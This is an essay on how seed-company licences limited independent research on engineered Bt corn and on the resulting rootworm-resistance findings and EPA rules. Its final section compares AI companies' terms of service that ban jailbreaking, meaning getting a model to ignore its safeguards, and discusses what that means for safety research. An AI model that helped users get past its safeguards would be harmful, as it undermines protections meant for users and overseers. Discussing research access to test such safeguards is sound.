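The companies had said no in January, but in late June their trade group, the American Seed Trade Association, brought them together with the entomologists in Ames, Iowa, to work out principles for research on seed already on sale. The main change in those five months was that the scientists' complaint had become public; they had gained no new legal rights.

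Both sides described it similarly. Sappington and colleagues credited the comments submitted to EPA, the press stories and public questioning at a panel that a National Academy of Sciences committee had convened. Shields had briefed the academy in March. Andrew LaVigne, the trade group's president, told Resilience that each company had been "hearing a little bit" from individual universities, but that the Ames meeting was an "Ah-ha!" moment for senior managers. If that is right, the private complaints failed partly because they reached each company separately and never got far up the hierarchy. LaVigne's account also favors the managers, whose representatives had refused the same request in January.

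The effect of the other pressures is a matter of inference. Unhappy corn growers could buy from a competitor, which probably mattered more than an editorial. The possibility of regulation may also have helped, since the scientists were pressing EPA to act and some talked of going to Congress if that failed. A voluntary agreement would make either step look less necessary. It would also require very little of Monsanto, which already had its 150 blanket permissions.

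## The research agreements that followed the protest

At the June 2009 meeting at Iowa State University in Ames, the American Seed Trade Association (ASTA) brokered a draft statement of principles for research on engineered seed already on sale. After much discussion and minor wording changes, the scientists agreed that the statement would solve most of their problems if the companies adopted it and cooperated. Andrew LaVigne, ASTA's president, said in Grist's *Genetically modified seed research* that the scientists and the companies had been "two communities talking past each other".

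ASTA's executive committee approved the principles in September. So did the food and agriculture board of the Biotechnology Industry Organization, a second trade group. The scientists hoped to have contracts in place before the 2010 growing season.

Sappington and colleagues wrote that success would mean public scientists could study any engineered seed on the market, compare rival companies' products and report the results, all without company oversight or permission. This freedom would cover every engineered crop, and research on weeds, plant diseases and ecology as well as insects. Companies would keep control only over work that infringed their patents. The agreements that followed gave the scientists part of this.

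### What the principles covered

The ASTA principles recommended that companies allow public scientists to do certain kinds of research and did not mention others. Sappington and colleagues listed both:

| Research that may be included | Research the principles do not address |
|---|---|
| Comparisons of yield and other field performance | Breeding with plants grown from the seed |
| Tests of composition, such as oil content | Reverse engineering patented traits or working out their genetic make-up |
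| Studies of end uses, such as animal feed | Developing methods to detect patented traits in seed |
| Comparisons of how well products work | Using non-commercial methods to detect patented traits |
| Studies of how a trait interacts with pest biology and pest control, including resistance management | Modifying or improving patented traits |
| Studies of how a trait interacts with the environment | |

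The principles neither forbade the research in the second column nor lifted the bag tag's ban on it, so a scientist who wanted to do it still had to ask the company.

Breeding, reverse engineering and improving a trait could all help a competitor, and the entomologists had not asked for them. The principles' omission of detection is harder to explain, because tracing where an engineered gene has spread does not help anyone copy it. In 2002 the plant geneticist Paul Gepts, of the University of California, Davis, tried to find out whether engineered corn had reached Mexican households, after reports that its DNA had got into local varieties. He asked three companies for seed to compare with the Mexican samples. According to Emily Waltz's *Nature Biotechnology* article, reprinted by GMWatch, Monsanto suggested a powder from Europe that did not work well for the experiment, Pioneer said it had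 no appropriate material, and Syngenta suggested collaborating with the Mexican government. The principles would not have helped a scientist who needed a new test to trace an engineered gene.

Eric Sachs of Monsanto defended this restriction in one of Jim Ruen's trade magazine articles, which GMWatch reposted. Sachs said that new detection methods might not be properly validated and could give misleading results, and that Monsanto provided tools to researchers who needed them. The concern about bad tests is reasonable, but this arrangement makes outside scientists rely on a company's tools to check that company's product.

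The principles also left some questions unclear. Neither column includes the amount of toxin in different plant tissues, which had been one of the hardest things to study. A scientist could argue that it belongs under pest biology, and a company could disagree. Doug Gurian-Sherman, a plant pathologist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, complained in GMWatch's *GM firms haven't relaxed their control over independent research* that the list contained nothing about risks to human health.

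### Why the research ban stayed on the bag

The scientists would have preferred the companies to remove the research ban from the bag tag, but the companies refused, for what Sappington and colleagues called "reasons of competitiveness in the marketplace". A more likely explanation than fear of copying is that no company wanted to go first. If one company opened its seed to testing while its rivals did not, only its products would risk a bad result. Fear of copying explains the refusal less well because a company could have reworded the tag to allow research only by public scientists.

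The companies could have solved that problem by changing their tags together, but antitrust law made this awkward. The American Seed Trade Association's *ASTA Anti-Trust Compliance Policy Statement* explains that competitors may not agree to conduct that inhibits competition, and that even discussing sensitive topics can be taken as a sign of an illegal agreement. Licence terms are part of what seed companies sell, so a trade group that dictated them to all its members would have run a legal risk, even if the purpose was to help scientists. ASTA therefore only made recommendations, which said that each company "must determine independently the terms" on which it would allow research.

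Antitrust law leaves a single company free to loosen its own contract, so it does not explain why no company dropped the ban by itself. It also would not have stopped EPA from requiring every company to make the change at once, as the scientists had asked.

### How a blanket agreement works

The companies offered blanket agreements, called Academic Research Licenses, and left the tag unchanged. A university signs one multi-year contract with a seed company that lists the kinds of research its scientists may do. For those scientists, the contract overrides the ban printed on the tag, so an entomologist at the university can buy a bag of seed and plant a trial without asking permission. In return, the university promises that its researchers will not copy the technology or plant the seed after the experiment ends. The ban still applies to a farmer who buys the same seed and to a scientist whose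 college has no contract.

The agreements greatly improved matters for scientists at the universities that had them, who no longer had to negotiate before each study and risk missing planting time. But extending them to everyone would be laborious. Four large companies sold engineered corn, and the country has more than 100 land-grant institutions, so covering them all would take more than 400 contracts, while changing the bag tags would have taken only one decision by each company.

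LaVigne told Grist that some of the smaller companies did not have enough lawyers to contact every university. The reporter asked why the companies did not simply publish their rules and take action against anyone who broke them. LaVigne answered that this was just the decision the companies had made.

Sappington and colleagues warned that even one company staying out of the agreements could still prevent a comparison of every company's seed. A university that had agreements with three of four companies could test those three companies' corn freely but would need special permission to test the fourth's, which might be the corn farmers most wanted to know about.

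### What the companies signed

Monsanto was ahead of other companies because it had already given blanket permissions for research. Elson Shields of Cornell, the protesters' spokesman, later admitted to Grist that he could have been doing research on Monsanto's seed all along. "We just didn't know it," he said, adding that Monsanto worked better with public scientists than any other company. This weakens the protesters' case about Monsanto's corn, but it does not excuse the company's earlier demand to approve everything that two universities published on its sugar beets. The company and the universities settled that dispute by compromise for the 2009 season.

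Some scientists who knew about an agreement were still unsure what it allowed. Monsanto's blanket agreement with Michigan State University covered "agronomic research", and the entomologist Chris DiFonzo could not tell whether this included studies of insects that are not pests. LaVigne told Ruen that every company probably had its own definition, but that the term would generally cover "observable activity in the field". Sachs defined it much more broadly, to include resistance management, pollen movement and effects on other species. DiFonzo had already seen two studies stopped or cut short, and said she would still get formal permission to be safe.

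By October 2009 Pioneer, Syngenta and Dow AgroSciences also said they had multi-year agreements with major universities, according to Waltz. All four companies said these agreements let scientists do and publish most agronomic research without asking about each study. A group at Penn State University drew up a list of research topics so it could ask the companies which of them the agreements covered.

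Publication terms matter as much as scope. Monsanto said that researchers could publish their findings "with reasonable notice to companies", Resilience reported. Seeing a paper early lets a company point out errors or prepare a rebuttal, but only a right of approval would let it block publication. The Agricultural Research Service, USDA's research arm, made the same distinction. Kalpana Reddy of its technology transfer office told Waltz that the service could sometimes let a company review results a set number of days before publication, but would not agree to anything like a general right of approval.

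That service signed its own umbrella licence with Monsanto in August 2010, nearly a year after ASTA approved the principles. Farmers had planted that year's corn months earlier, so the first full season under the licence was 2011. The delay affected Thomas Sappington and his co-author Bruce Hibbard, who had pushed for the change and both worked for the service. According to the Organic Seed Alliance's *Is a New Agreement Between USDA and Biotech Progress?* (2010), the licence allowed research on how crops interact with their environment and which varieties perform best, but not breeding.

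By 2013 Monsanto had an agreement that covered every university in the United States. The other companies were still choosing which universities to sign with.

### The dispute over resistant insects

Within months of the Ames meeting, the companies disagreed about what the principles meant for colonies of resistant insects, which are among the most useful tools for studying resistance. To make one, researchers rear insects on Bt plants or toxin, breed the survivors, and repeat this for many generations until most of the insects survive.

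Researchers can then cross these insects with ordinary ones and feed the offspring Bt corn. If many of the offspring survive, one copy of the resistance gene is enough to protect an insect, and a refuge will do much less to slow resistance. EPA's advisers lacked this kind of information when they considered Pioneer's smaller refuge in February 2009. Researchers can also use a colony to test for cross-resistance, meaning that insects resistant to one toxin also survive a different one. If they do, corn that contains both toxins will lose its effectiveness sooner than it would without cross-resistance.

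The principles allow studies of pest biology, including those "related to resistance management". Scientists were told informally by two of the major companies that this wording specifically allowed colonies of resistant insects, and by two others that it did not. Sappington and colleagues did not name the companies or report their reasons. The companies that said no may have worried that resistant insects would escape, or thought that creating such insects went beyond studying them. But the permissive reading seems better, because it is hard to manage resistance without knowing how insects inherit it.

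The split could seriously limit research that covered several companies. Suppose each of the four sells corn with a different toxin, and a laboratory wants to test for cross-resistance among them. It would breed one colony on each company's corn and feed each colony the other three companies' corn, for twelve tests in all. If two companies forbid colonies bred on their corn, six of those tests are impossible, even if the two companies allow everything else. The remaining six cannot fully replace them, because insects resistant to toxin A may survive toxin B even if insects resistant to toxin B do not survive toxin A.

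Sappington and colleagues expected similar disputes over cross-resistance and non-pest species. Shields had told Ruen earlier in 2009 that companies would not permit cross-resistance studies, although the results would be relevant to pending EPA decisions.

Scientists could not appeal to anyone to settle these disagreements. Ruen had written before the Ames meeting that a researcher who was refused permission had no "court of appeals", and the principles did not create one. Each company interpreted the wording for itself, and in May 2010 Resilience reported that the companies were still divided over resistant colonies.

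### Whether the agreements worked

A few years later, Glenna, Tooker and colleagues (2015), a team of sociologists and entomologists, surveyed members of two regional groups of entomologists, some from public institutions and some from companies, for *Intellectual Property, Scientific Independence, and the Efficacy and Environmental Impacts*. They asked the scientists whether the ASTA agreement was adequate and whether they had run into limits on research about how well engineered crops work or how they affect the environment. They found that such limits existed and concluded that these were probably harming some kinds of public knowledge about the crops.

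The survey is better evidence than a few interviews because it covers whole groups of specialists, including people who worked for industry. But it relies on scientists' accounts of their own experience, and some of them may have taken part in the protest. It also cannot show what the missing studies would have found.

The case that the agreements largely solved the problem depends heavily on Shields, whose approval counts for a lot because he had led the complaint. He told Grist in 2013 that the system was "working fine" for scientists at major agricultural schools that had negotiated agreements. The sceptics' blog post *Do Seed Companies Restrict Research?* (2013) relied on that interview when it concluded that the story had "a mostly happy ending".

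But Shields had set a higher standard in 2010, when he told Resilience that he would be optimistic if companies stopped choosing which universities to deal with, and if he could publish a paper they disliked without becoming a "bad scientist". In 2013 he said companies were still choosing. He did not know how they chose, but said a company might avoid a university because it disliked the work of someone there. If so, the agreements freed many scientists but still let companies exclude the ones they most wanted to avoid.

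This was close to what Gurian-Sherman had predicted. He told Resilience that companies would supply the scientists they favoured and keep others waiting, creating an illusion that research was open to all. In *No Seeds, No Independent Research*, a 2011 Los Angeles Times article, he added that companies could back out of the agreements and that the public had no idea how far they went or how common they were. He wrote that scientists at institutions without an agreement were "still out in the cold".

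The objection about secrecy seems the hardest of these to answer. Gurian-Sherman gave no example of a company backing out, and the number of scientists without an agreement could shrink as companies signed more agreements. But when an agreement is secret, a reader of a Bt corn study cannot tell whether its author was free to choose the question or had to notify the company before publishing. Even the sceptics' post, which was much more favourable to the companies, said that the agreements should be more transparent and that a legal requirement to allow research might be better.

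The agreements also did not cover seed that was not yet on sale. Bill Freese of the Center for Food Safety, a group critical of engineered crops, told Resilience that independent studies mattered most before a crop went on sale, because it is almost impossible to get one withdrawn after approval. Shields also thought it was a problem that he could not tell farmers which new seeds would suit their conditions, or look for unwanted effects, until the seeds were on the market. The entomologists had accepted secrecy for products in development, so this gap was partly a result of what they had asked for.

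A blanket agreement lets a scientist test a company's seed but does not pay for the trial. Shields considered funding a larger problem than permission. He told Grist that public funding had eroded dramatically during his 30 years as a scientist, which made researchers more dependent on private money.

### What seed licences say now

The ban on research is still in the contracts that farmers sign. *Seeds for Rent* (Spiegel, Wickham and Zamurs, 2025) examines the agreements of the three largest American seed companies, Bayer (which bought Monsanto), Corteva (the successor to Pioneer and Dow AgroSciences) and Syngenta. These companies typically forbid growers to use the seed for research or to let anyone else do so. The terms on the bag tag bind even a farmer who has not signed the full agreement. The three companies and a fourth, AgReliant, sell 80 percent of the country's corn seed, so a farmer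 who dislikes these terms has few other suppliers.

Companies can also change the terms without negotiating. Changes by Corteva and Syngenta take effect as soon as the company posts them online. Bayer's take effect when the grower next uses the technology or after 30 days, whichever comes first. Syngenta, which last updated its agreement in March 2026, requires growers to sign it before planting the company's corn or soybeans.

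The companies keep broad rights to do their own research on the farm. Corteva's contract lets its staff enter the fields, examine the crop and sample plants and soil if the company gives three days' written notice. This right continues for a year after the contract ends. The farmer may not invite an independent scientist to test the crop unless that scientist has separate permission.

According to Spiegel and colleagues, farmers have to follow the terms of every company whose technology is in the seed, and Syngenta's 2021 agreement listed more than 50 patents licensed from Bayer, Corteva and BASF. This could complicate a blanket research agreement, because the company that signs it may not own all the technology in the seed. Syngenta had given a similar reason for refusing comparisons before 2009.

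Gurian-Sherman proposed that Congress exempt agricultural research from patent law. USDA's *More and Better Choices for Farmers* (2023) reports that France, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland have research exemptions in their patent laws, and recommends that USDA and the US patent office consider one. Much of the support for an exemption came from plant breeders, who wanted to develop new varieties from patented ones, which goes well beyond what the entomologists had asked for.

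A patent exemption might not help much by itself. Companies already use contracts to override the research exemption in the 1970 Plant Variety Protection Act, and Spiegel and colleagues point out that no law prevents this. Several commenters to USDA complained that the practice was becoming more common. To allow research on seed that anyone can buy, Congress would probably have to limit what the contracts can forbid as well as what the patents cover.

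In October 2024 the government took a smaller step when USDA encouraged the patent office to review its guidance on how much breeding history a patent must disclose and on access to the seed samples that patent owners deposit (USDA, 2024). That month USDA also issued guidance advising its own plant researchers to consult the department's lawyers before they give up research on a product because of patent worries. This guidance covers observing how patented plants grow, including trials that compare the yield and disease resistance of several varieties.

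## What outside scientists found about Bt corn, 2009 to 2025

After 2009, university scientists showed that rootworms were evolving resistance to Bt corn, which the companies still denied. The evidence for this is strong, but it is much less clear that the research agreements made the discovery possible. EPA did not tighten its rules until resistance was common in Iowa.

### Rootworms from four Iowa fields

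In the summer of 2009, Iowa farmers called Iowa State University's extension service about Bt corn that was leaning or falling over, a sign that rootworms had eaten the roots. The corn contained Cry3Bb1, a Monsanto toxin on the market since 2003. *Field-Evolved Resistance to Bt Maize by Western Corn Rootworm* (Gassmann, Petzold-Maxwell and colleagues, 2011) reports laboratory findings on beetles collected from these fields.

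The team collected adult beetles from four problem fields and from five control fields where nobody had reported unexpected damage to Bt corn. They also dug up roots at three of the problem fields, where rootworms had eaten an average of 1.8 rings of roots on the university's scale of 0 to 3. A chemical test confirmed that the plants were making the toxin, so the farmers had not planted the wrong seed.

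The beetles laid eggs, which the researchers kept cold for at least five months to imitate winter. They put the newly hatched larvae on potted corn plants, 10 to 20 per plant. Half went on Cry3Bb1 corn and half on a nearly identical hybrid without a rootworm toxin. After 17 days the researchers counted the survivors.

Many larvae die even on ordinary corn. To correct for this, the researchers in effect divided the survival rate on Bt corn by the rate on the matching ordinary corn. If 40 percent of larvae survive on ordinary corn and 20 percent on Bt corn, the corrected survival is 0.5. Corrected survival on Cry3Bb1 corn averaged 0.52 for insects from the problem fields and 0.17 for those from the control fields.

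The team ran the same test on corn with Cry34/35Ab1, the pair of proteins in the lady beetle dispute, and both groups averaged 0.11. The insects from the problem fields had an advantage only on Cry3Bb1 corn, so they were probably not just hardier in general. Every problem field had grown Cry3Bb1 corn for at least three years in a row.

Across the nine fields, survival on Cry3Bb1 corn rose with the number of years farmers had grown it (a correlation of 0.83). The highest survival score among the control fields, 0.32, came from the only one that had grown this corn for several consecutive years. Its plants were still standing, so resistance may have been building there before it caused visible damage.

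The four fields came to light through complaints, so they cannot show how common resistance was. The researchers did not ask farmers about refuges and could only suggest that missing refuges had contributed. But the evidence that these insects had evolved resistance was good. It was the first such case in any beetle, and further cases soon followed. Scientists reported similar results for seven more Iowa populations from 2010 and confirmed resistance in two Illinois populations from 2011 (Cullen 2013, *Western Corn Rootworm Field-evolved Resistance to Bt Corn and Insect Resistance Management*). Shrestha, Dunbar and colleagues later tested beetles collected in 2013 and 2014 and found that every field population was resistant to Cry3Bb1, including those from fields where farmers rotated their crops (2018, *Effects of field history on resistance to Bt maize*).

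Corn loses 15 to 17 percent of its yield for each ring of roots that rootworms eat, according to Gassmann's 2021 review, *Resistance to Bt Maize by Western Corn Rootworm*. At that rate, plants damaged as badly as those in the problem fields would lose more than a quarter of their yield.

### What the discovery owed to the agreements

The Iowa tests used commercial hybrids from DeKalb, a Monsanto brand, and Mycogen, then a Dow AgroSciences brand. Gassmann and colleagues do not say how they got the seed or under what licence. Because the eggs needed five months of cold, the larval tests cannot have begun before early 2010. By then the seed trade association had approved its principles, and all four big companies said they had agreements with major universities, so a blanket agreement could well have covered the work.

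Monsanto's blanket permissions predated the protest, though, and the team needed only Monsanto's corn for its main finding. The newer agreements are more likely to have helped with Dow's corn, which the team needed to show that the resistance was specific to one toxin.

Public scientists had also managed some research of this kind before 2009. Thomas Sappington, one of the protesters, co-wrote a 2008 paper that Gassmann and colleagues cite. It reported that rootworms bred on Cry3Bb1 corn in a greenhouse survived better on it within three generations. That would take three years in the field, which matches what happened in Iowa.

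The case that the agreements helped is stronger for the research that followed. Cullen reported that by January 2013 entomologists were screening beetles from more than 40 fields in six states against all three types of rootworm toxin then on sale. Under the old system, each laboratory might have needed separate permission from several companies. Minutes by NCCC46 (2012), the rootworm committee behind the 2009 protest, record that scientists in Missouri already had colonies resistant to all the toxins. In 2009 two companies had said that the principles did not allow such colonies.

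The same minutes show that members were still working to set up blanket agreements at universities more than two years after the industry approved the principles. The agreements probably made research on resistance broader and faster, but there is only weak evidence that they made the original discovery possible.

Scientists also needed more than seed. Companies usually tested rootworms by feeding them purified toxin in an artificial diet. Public scientists had difficulty repeating this test because the purified proteins were proprietary and hard to obtain, according to the minutes of the committee's June 2012 meeting with NC205, its sister group for other corn insects (NC205/NCCC46, 2012).

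Gassmann's method avoided this problem by using living plants, so a laboratory needed only seed and equipment. Gassmann had filed a provisional patent on the test but agreed to share it with other public laboratories. The two committees adopted it as their standard in October 2012, according to NCCC46/NC205 (2012). The test cost $8,000 to $10,000 for each beetle population collected and tested.

### What the companies had told EPA

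Companies had been sending EPA rootworm monitoring reports since 2002, according to EPA (2024). Monsanto's reports for 2010 included unexpected damage to Cry3Bb1 corn, so the company had disclosed at least part of the problem.

*EPA Needs Better Data, Plans and Tools to Manage Insect Resistance* (2016), an audit by the EPA's Office of Inspector General, found that the companies had not reported the Iowa case of resistance. EPA staff and an academic expert told the auditors that the companies had denied Gassmann's findings.

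EPA required a diet-based test to confirm resistance, but so many rootworms died during the test that the results were usually inconclusive. A company could therefore report badly damaged fields year after year without confirming that the insects were resistant. The companies also tested insects from random places in the Corn Belt each year, but these tests were of little help because they did not track the same populations over time.

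The evidence is only a few anecdotes, but it suggests that the companies' reports understated the problems with Bt corn. At the October 2012 meeting, a Minnesota farmer described reporting damage to a company in 2009 and said nobody had followed up or collected beetles. According to NCCC46, farmers in Texas had started using insecticide on their Bt corn, although Monsanto had no reports of poorly performing fields there. Someone told the inspector general's staff that they had phoned a company about something odd in a field and the company was not interested.

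Companies sometimes published unfavorable findings about their own products. Scientists at Dow AgroSciences described resistant fall armyworms in Puerto Rico in a 2010 journal article, which Gassmann and colleagues cite. Bruce Tabashnik had earlier learned about this case through a freedom-of-information request.

### The letter of March 2012

Two EPA scientists attended the rootworm committee's meeting in January 2012, where members discussed resistance tests, the use of insecticide on Bt corn and what should trigger a company's action plan. The EPA scientists said they always welcomed the committee's advice but could not directly ask for it. The committee then voted, with nobody against, to write to the agency and put the letter in a public docket, and members agreed to sign as individuals.

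This was a change from 2009, when most of the protesters had withheld their names. The later signatories included Sappington and Chris DiFonzo, who had both been involved in the earlier protest. The scientists may have felt safer because relations with the companies had improved, or because they could now cite published results.

Twenty-two entomologists signed the letter, dated 5 March 2012. They were most worried about SmartStax, a newer corn that combined Cry3Bb1 with Cry34/35Ab1. EPA had let farmers plant a refuge of only 5 percent with it, down from 20 percent, because a rootworm would have to survive two toxins. But if the rootworms in a field already resisted Cry3Bb1, control would depend almost entirely on the other toxin, and the smaller refuge would do less to slow resistance to it. The signers also warned that adding insecticide to Bt corn could hide a toxin's failure.

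In the letter, the scientists asked for more than EPA could order, according to an NPR report carried by GBH. They wanted companies to stop routinely putting rootworm toxins into their most productive hybrids, because farmers who want hybrids without the toxins "often have few options." They also wanted farmers in some areas to stop planting rootworm Bt corn or to plant it only occasionally.

Monsanto answered that rootworms had caused excessive damage on just 0.2 percent of the acres planted with its rootworm corn. Even if accurate, that figure was not very reassuring, because resistance starts in patches, and by the time damage is widespread it is too late to prevent resistance.

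Entomologists disagreed about the remedy. Tabashnik and Fred Gould of North Carolina State University, who did not sign the letter, wanted EPA to require much larger refuges. Patrick Porter of Texas A&M, who coordinated the letter, said there was not enough conventional seed to do that in 2012 and feared that a sudden change could sharply raise corn prices. Conventional seed was short partly because companies had put the toxins into so many of their best hybrids, a practice the letter criticised.

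### How long EPA took

EPA's scientists accepted the outside findings fairly quickly. In November 2011, four months after the Iowa paper appeared, EPA ecologist Jeannette Martinez wrote that Monsanto's efforts were "inadequate and likely to miss early resistance events". In the same memo, reported by eFeedLink (2011), she wrote that EPA suspected resistance in parts of Iowa, Illinois, Minnesota and Nebraska.

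By October 2012 EPA's resistance team had concluded that the resistance was real. But according to the minutes of that month's meeting, any order would come too late for the 2013 planting because companies had already sold most of the seed. It was also unclear whether the agency's decision-makers would follow their scientists' advice.

EPA's rules provided for a remedial plan once resistance was confirmed, including a halt to local sales of similar Bt corn. Monsanto disputed that there was resistance and opposed the plan. The inspector general found that the company conceded only after the growing season had passed, when the plan would no longer have worked. In the meantime, Monsanto had advised farmers to rotate crops, add insecticide or switch to other Bt corn, although it did not accept that the legal threshold for action had been met.

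EPA consulted its Scientific Advisory Panel on the question in December 2013, proposed new rules in January 2015 and issued the final version in February 2016. EPA's *Framework to Delay Corn Rootworm Resistance* requires companies to investigate reports of unexpected damage, using the same damage thresholds across the industry, and no longer lets them rely on random sampling. If a company confirms resistance, it must take measures on the affected farmland within half a mile of the site and notify other growers there who planted the same trait. The company may not sell corn protected only by the failed toxin in that area, and farmers there who plant combined-toxin corn containing the failed toxin must also plant a 20 percent refuge.

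The plant-based test from Iowa State became one of three that companies may use to confirm resistance, along with a test developed by Pioneer and an improved diet test. EPA did not want to rely on Gassmann's method alone because companies reported trouble repeating it, and some academic scientists also wanted to keep diet tests because they were more precise. Companies need EPA's approval before using any of the three.

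The final framework was less strict for farmers than the proposal. GMO Journal's *EPA's Proposed Framework to Delay Corn Rootworm* (2015) reported that EPA had considered limiting farmers in high-risk areas to two consecutive years of Bt corn, unless they used other approved methods. The final framework has companies promote crop rotation but generally leaves the choice to growers. Tabashnik called the plan "a step in the right direction" but thought it needed "more teeth", according to Strip-Till Farmer.

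Outside research changed EPA's rules, but it took six and a half years from the first beetle collections. Gassmann's review reports that by 2012, Iowa rootworms resistant to Cry3Bb1 also resisted two related toxins, mCry3A and eCry3.1Ab. The rules came too late to keep Cry3Bb1 effective in much of Iowa, though they might still slow resistance elsewhere.

A faster response might only have delayed resistance. Ken Ostlie told the October 2012 meeting that the resistance genes seemed to be everywhere and relatively common. If so, some resistance was probably inevitable with the refuges farmers were planting. But earlier action could have reduced the pressure on Cry34/35Ab1, to which scientists had found no resistance in Iowa fields through 2012.

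The inspector general also criticised EPA for giving researchers and farmers no direct way to report resistance. They had to go through the companies, which had a large stake in whether resistance was found. EPA replied that scattered reports would be of little use because it lacked the staff to investigate them. It preferred to have the companies investigate, under threat of losing their registrations, and pointed out that its staff already spoke with the two committees every month in the growing season. These calls let organised scientists reach EPA, but they were less useful to a farmer whose seed company was not interested in a report of resistance.

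EPA agreed in 2016 to make the companies' monitoring data public, and the inspector general found no legal obstacle to doing so. The agency now lists the rootworm reports online, but outsiders still have to file a freedom-of-information request to read them in full.

### Twelve years of university trials

The Iowa study showed resistance in a few fields. *Too much of a good thing* (Ye, DiFonzo and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) estimated how much protection rootworm Bt corn had lost across the Corn Belt and what farmers had lost by planting too much of it. Its 20 authors included Gassmann, as well as DiFonzo and Christian Krupke, who had both spoken out in 2009. They combined 12 years of university field trials with surveys of what farmers planted in ten states.

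The team estimated how well the toxins worked by comparing root damage in Bt and ordinary corn grown in the trials. Iowa State University reports that their effectiveness fell from 92 percent in 2005 to 80 percent in 2016. If these figures are the share of damage prevented, the share not prevented rose 2.5-fold, from 8 percent to 20 percent.

The paper also argues that many farmers were buying protection they did not need. In Indiana, Michigan and Ohio, where most farmers rotate their crops, rootworms reduced yields by only 8.5 bushels an acre, compared with 47.5 in the seven states further west. Yet farmers there planted rootworm Bt corn on about half of their corn acres between 2014 and 2016, when the best rate would have been 18 percent. The seed cost an extra $25.70 an acre, and planting less of it could have saved farmers in the three states $99 million a year. In *Consequences of overplanting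 rootworm-resistant maize in the US Corn Belt*, Beckwith estimates the loss for the whole region at $1.6 billion.

Economists usually explain this kind of overuse as a tragedy of the commons, in which each farmer benefits from using the toxin while all farmers share the losses from resistance. David Hennessy, an economist who worked on the paper, said in Purdue University's *Midwestern field trials suggest overuse of rootworm-resistant corn reduces farmers’ profits* (2025) that many farmers were using more than was even in their own interest. The exact figures depend on a model of future pests and resistance, so they are less certain than the measured root damage. But if the overall finding is right, better information could both help farmers and slow resistance.

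However, farmers who wanted the best hybrids may have had to take rootworm toxins too, because companies usually bundle the toxins with other valued traits, such as high yield. The 22 entomologists had complained of this in 2012. Ye and colleagues call for a "more diversified and transparent seed supply", which seems to be more about what farmers can buy than about what scientists can study.

Krupke said the work showed the value of public datasets from long-term applied research, and Hennessy said data this good were rare because it is hard to get the plots year after year. The trials began in 2005, four years before the protest, so the agreements cannot account for all of the data, though they may have made the later trials easier to run. The full analysis appeared nine years after the last trial it covered, too late to help farmers who had been overpaying since at least 2014.

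In *Rootworm resistance to Bt associated with increased injury to corn pyramids*, Tabashnik and Carriere (2025) linked Bt resistance to greater damage even in newer corn that combines Bt toxins with RNA interference, which kills insects by shutting down one of their genes.

### Industry ties and favourable results

The Iowa study had public funding from USDA and the university. Gassmann and colleagues disclosed that he had also received money for other research from Dow, Monsanto, Pioneer, Syngenta and Bayer. So a scientist with industry funding could still publish a result that Monsanto disliked, but one case is weak evidence of how industry ties affect research in general.

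The best evidence on Bt crops comes from Guillemaud and colleagues, who found that studies with industry ties more often favoured the companies. They counted a study as tied to industry if a company employed any of its authors or paid for any of the work. Two of them separately judged each article's conclusion from its title and abstract, without knowing who had written or funded the article. They were able to determine whether industry ties existed for 579 of the 672 articles.

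| Conclusion for the companies | Articles with a tie (229) | Articles without a tie (350) |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 54% | 36% |
| Neutral | 29% | 35% |
| Unfavourable | 17% | 29% |

Part of the gap comes from the choice of topic. About half of the articles with ties were about how well a crop controlled pests, compared with 30 percent of the others. The others were more often about how long the protection would last. Studies of pest control were favourable about twice as often. But articles with ties were also more favourable than others on the same topic, and this accounted for more of the gap than the choice of topic did.

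Companies may have supported research on their better products or blocked unfavourable papers, so the gap need not mean that their money changed anyone's conclusions. Results could also affect which ties appear on a paper. A company might prefer not to be named as a funder after a bad result, and academics might be more willing to offer company scientists co-authorship after a good one. The method also misses some connections, and would class the Iowa study as free of ties because the companies had funded only Gassmann's other work.

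The pattern may not hold for every question about Bt crops. A 2022 review, *Does the growing of Bt maize change abundance or ecological function*, covered effects on animals that the toxins are not meant to kill. Studies with industry involvement found fewer invertebrates in Bt corn than in ordinary corn, the opposite of what one would expect if companies were hiding harm. But two articles supplied more than half of the records in the overall analysis, so this is only modest evidence against bias.

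Opponents of engineered crops fund research too. *Characterization of scientific studies usually cited as evidence of adverse effects* examined 35 studies that critics cite against engineered food. All 35 declared no competing interests, but four had ties through their authors or funding. Three of the four received support from a committee financed by a foundation that backs campaigns against the crops.

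Guillemaud and colleagues thought companies should still help pay for research, since they profit from the crops. They proposed a common fund with contributions from companies, governments and other groups. An independent agency would run it, and a scientific committee independent of the funders would choose the projects. The corn entomologists discussed a similar idea in June 2012, after the industry offered to fund their work on resistance. Rick Hellmich, a USDA entomologist, said public scientists had already used a steering committee of this sort for research on Bt corn and monarch butterflies.

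## Terms of service and the proposal for a safe harbor, 2023 to 2026

An AI company's terms of service can hinder research much as the bag tag on engineered seed did. Seed companies banned research outright, while AI companies ban particular acts, including some that safety researchers can hardly avoid.

### What the terms forbid

The most troublesome clauses ban "jailbreaking", which means getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits users from bypassing the guardrails without the company's prior authorization, for example by "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs". OpenAI's *Education Terms* prohibit users from acting to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", and its agreement with business and API customers has nearly the same wording. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans "manipulating the model to contravene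 our policies".

Testing a safeguard properly means trying to get past it in many ways. Every successful attempt breaks these rules, and a failed one may too.

Bans on reverse engineering are vaguer. OpenAI's users may not try to discover the "underlying components" of its models. Read broadly, this ban could cover a study that infers a model's size from its answers. The ban in Google's general terms is narrower, covering reverse engineering meant "to extract trade secrets or other proprietary information".

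The companies also restrict what users may do with a model's answers. OpenAI forbids using them to develop competing models, and Anthropic forbids using them to train any AI model without its authorization. An academic who wanted to train a small model on Claude's answers to see whether it picks up Claude's biases would need Anthropic's permission, even if nobody sold the model.

Some less conspicuous clauses could affect publication. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* forbid customers to disclose the output of some early-release models without written permission, although Google exempts a list of models on its business platform. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) prohibit conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Anthropic probably did not have safety researchers in mind, but an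 accurate finding can hurt a company's reputation.

Companies mostly enforce these rules by restricting accounts. Anthropic may suspend a user it only suspects of a violation, and its consumer terms let it do so without notice. According to the help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, repeated violations may lead to restrictions on a person's whole Google account. Google faced an outcry in late November 2026 after it suspended the Google account of a developer who used Antigravity, its coding tool. Sharma (2026) reports in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* that Google then promised that users who broke Antigravity's rules would lose access only to that tool. The promise does not cover Google's other AI products, so researchers who test those could still lose access to their email.

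### Why companies have these rules

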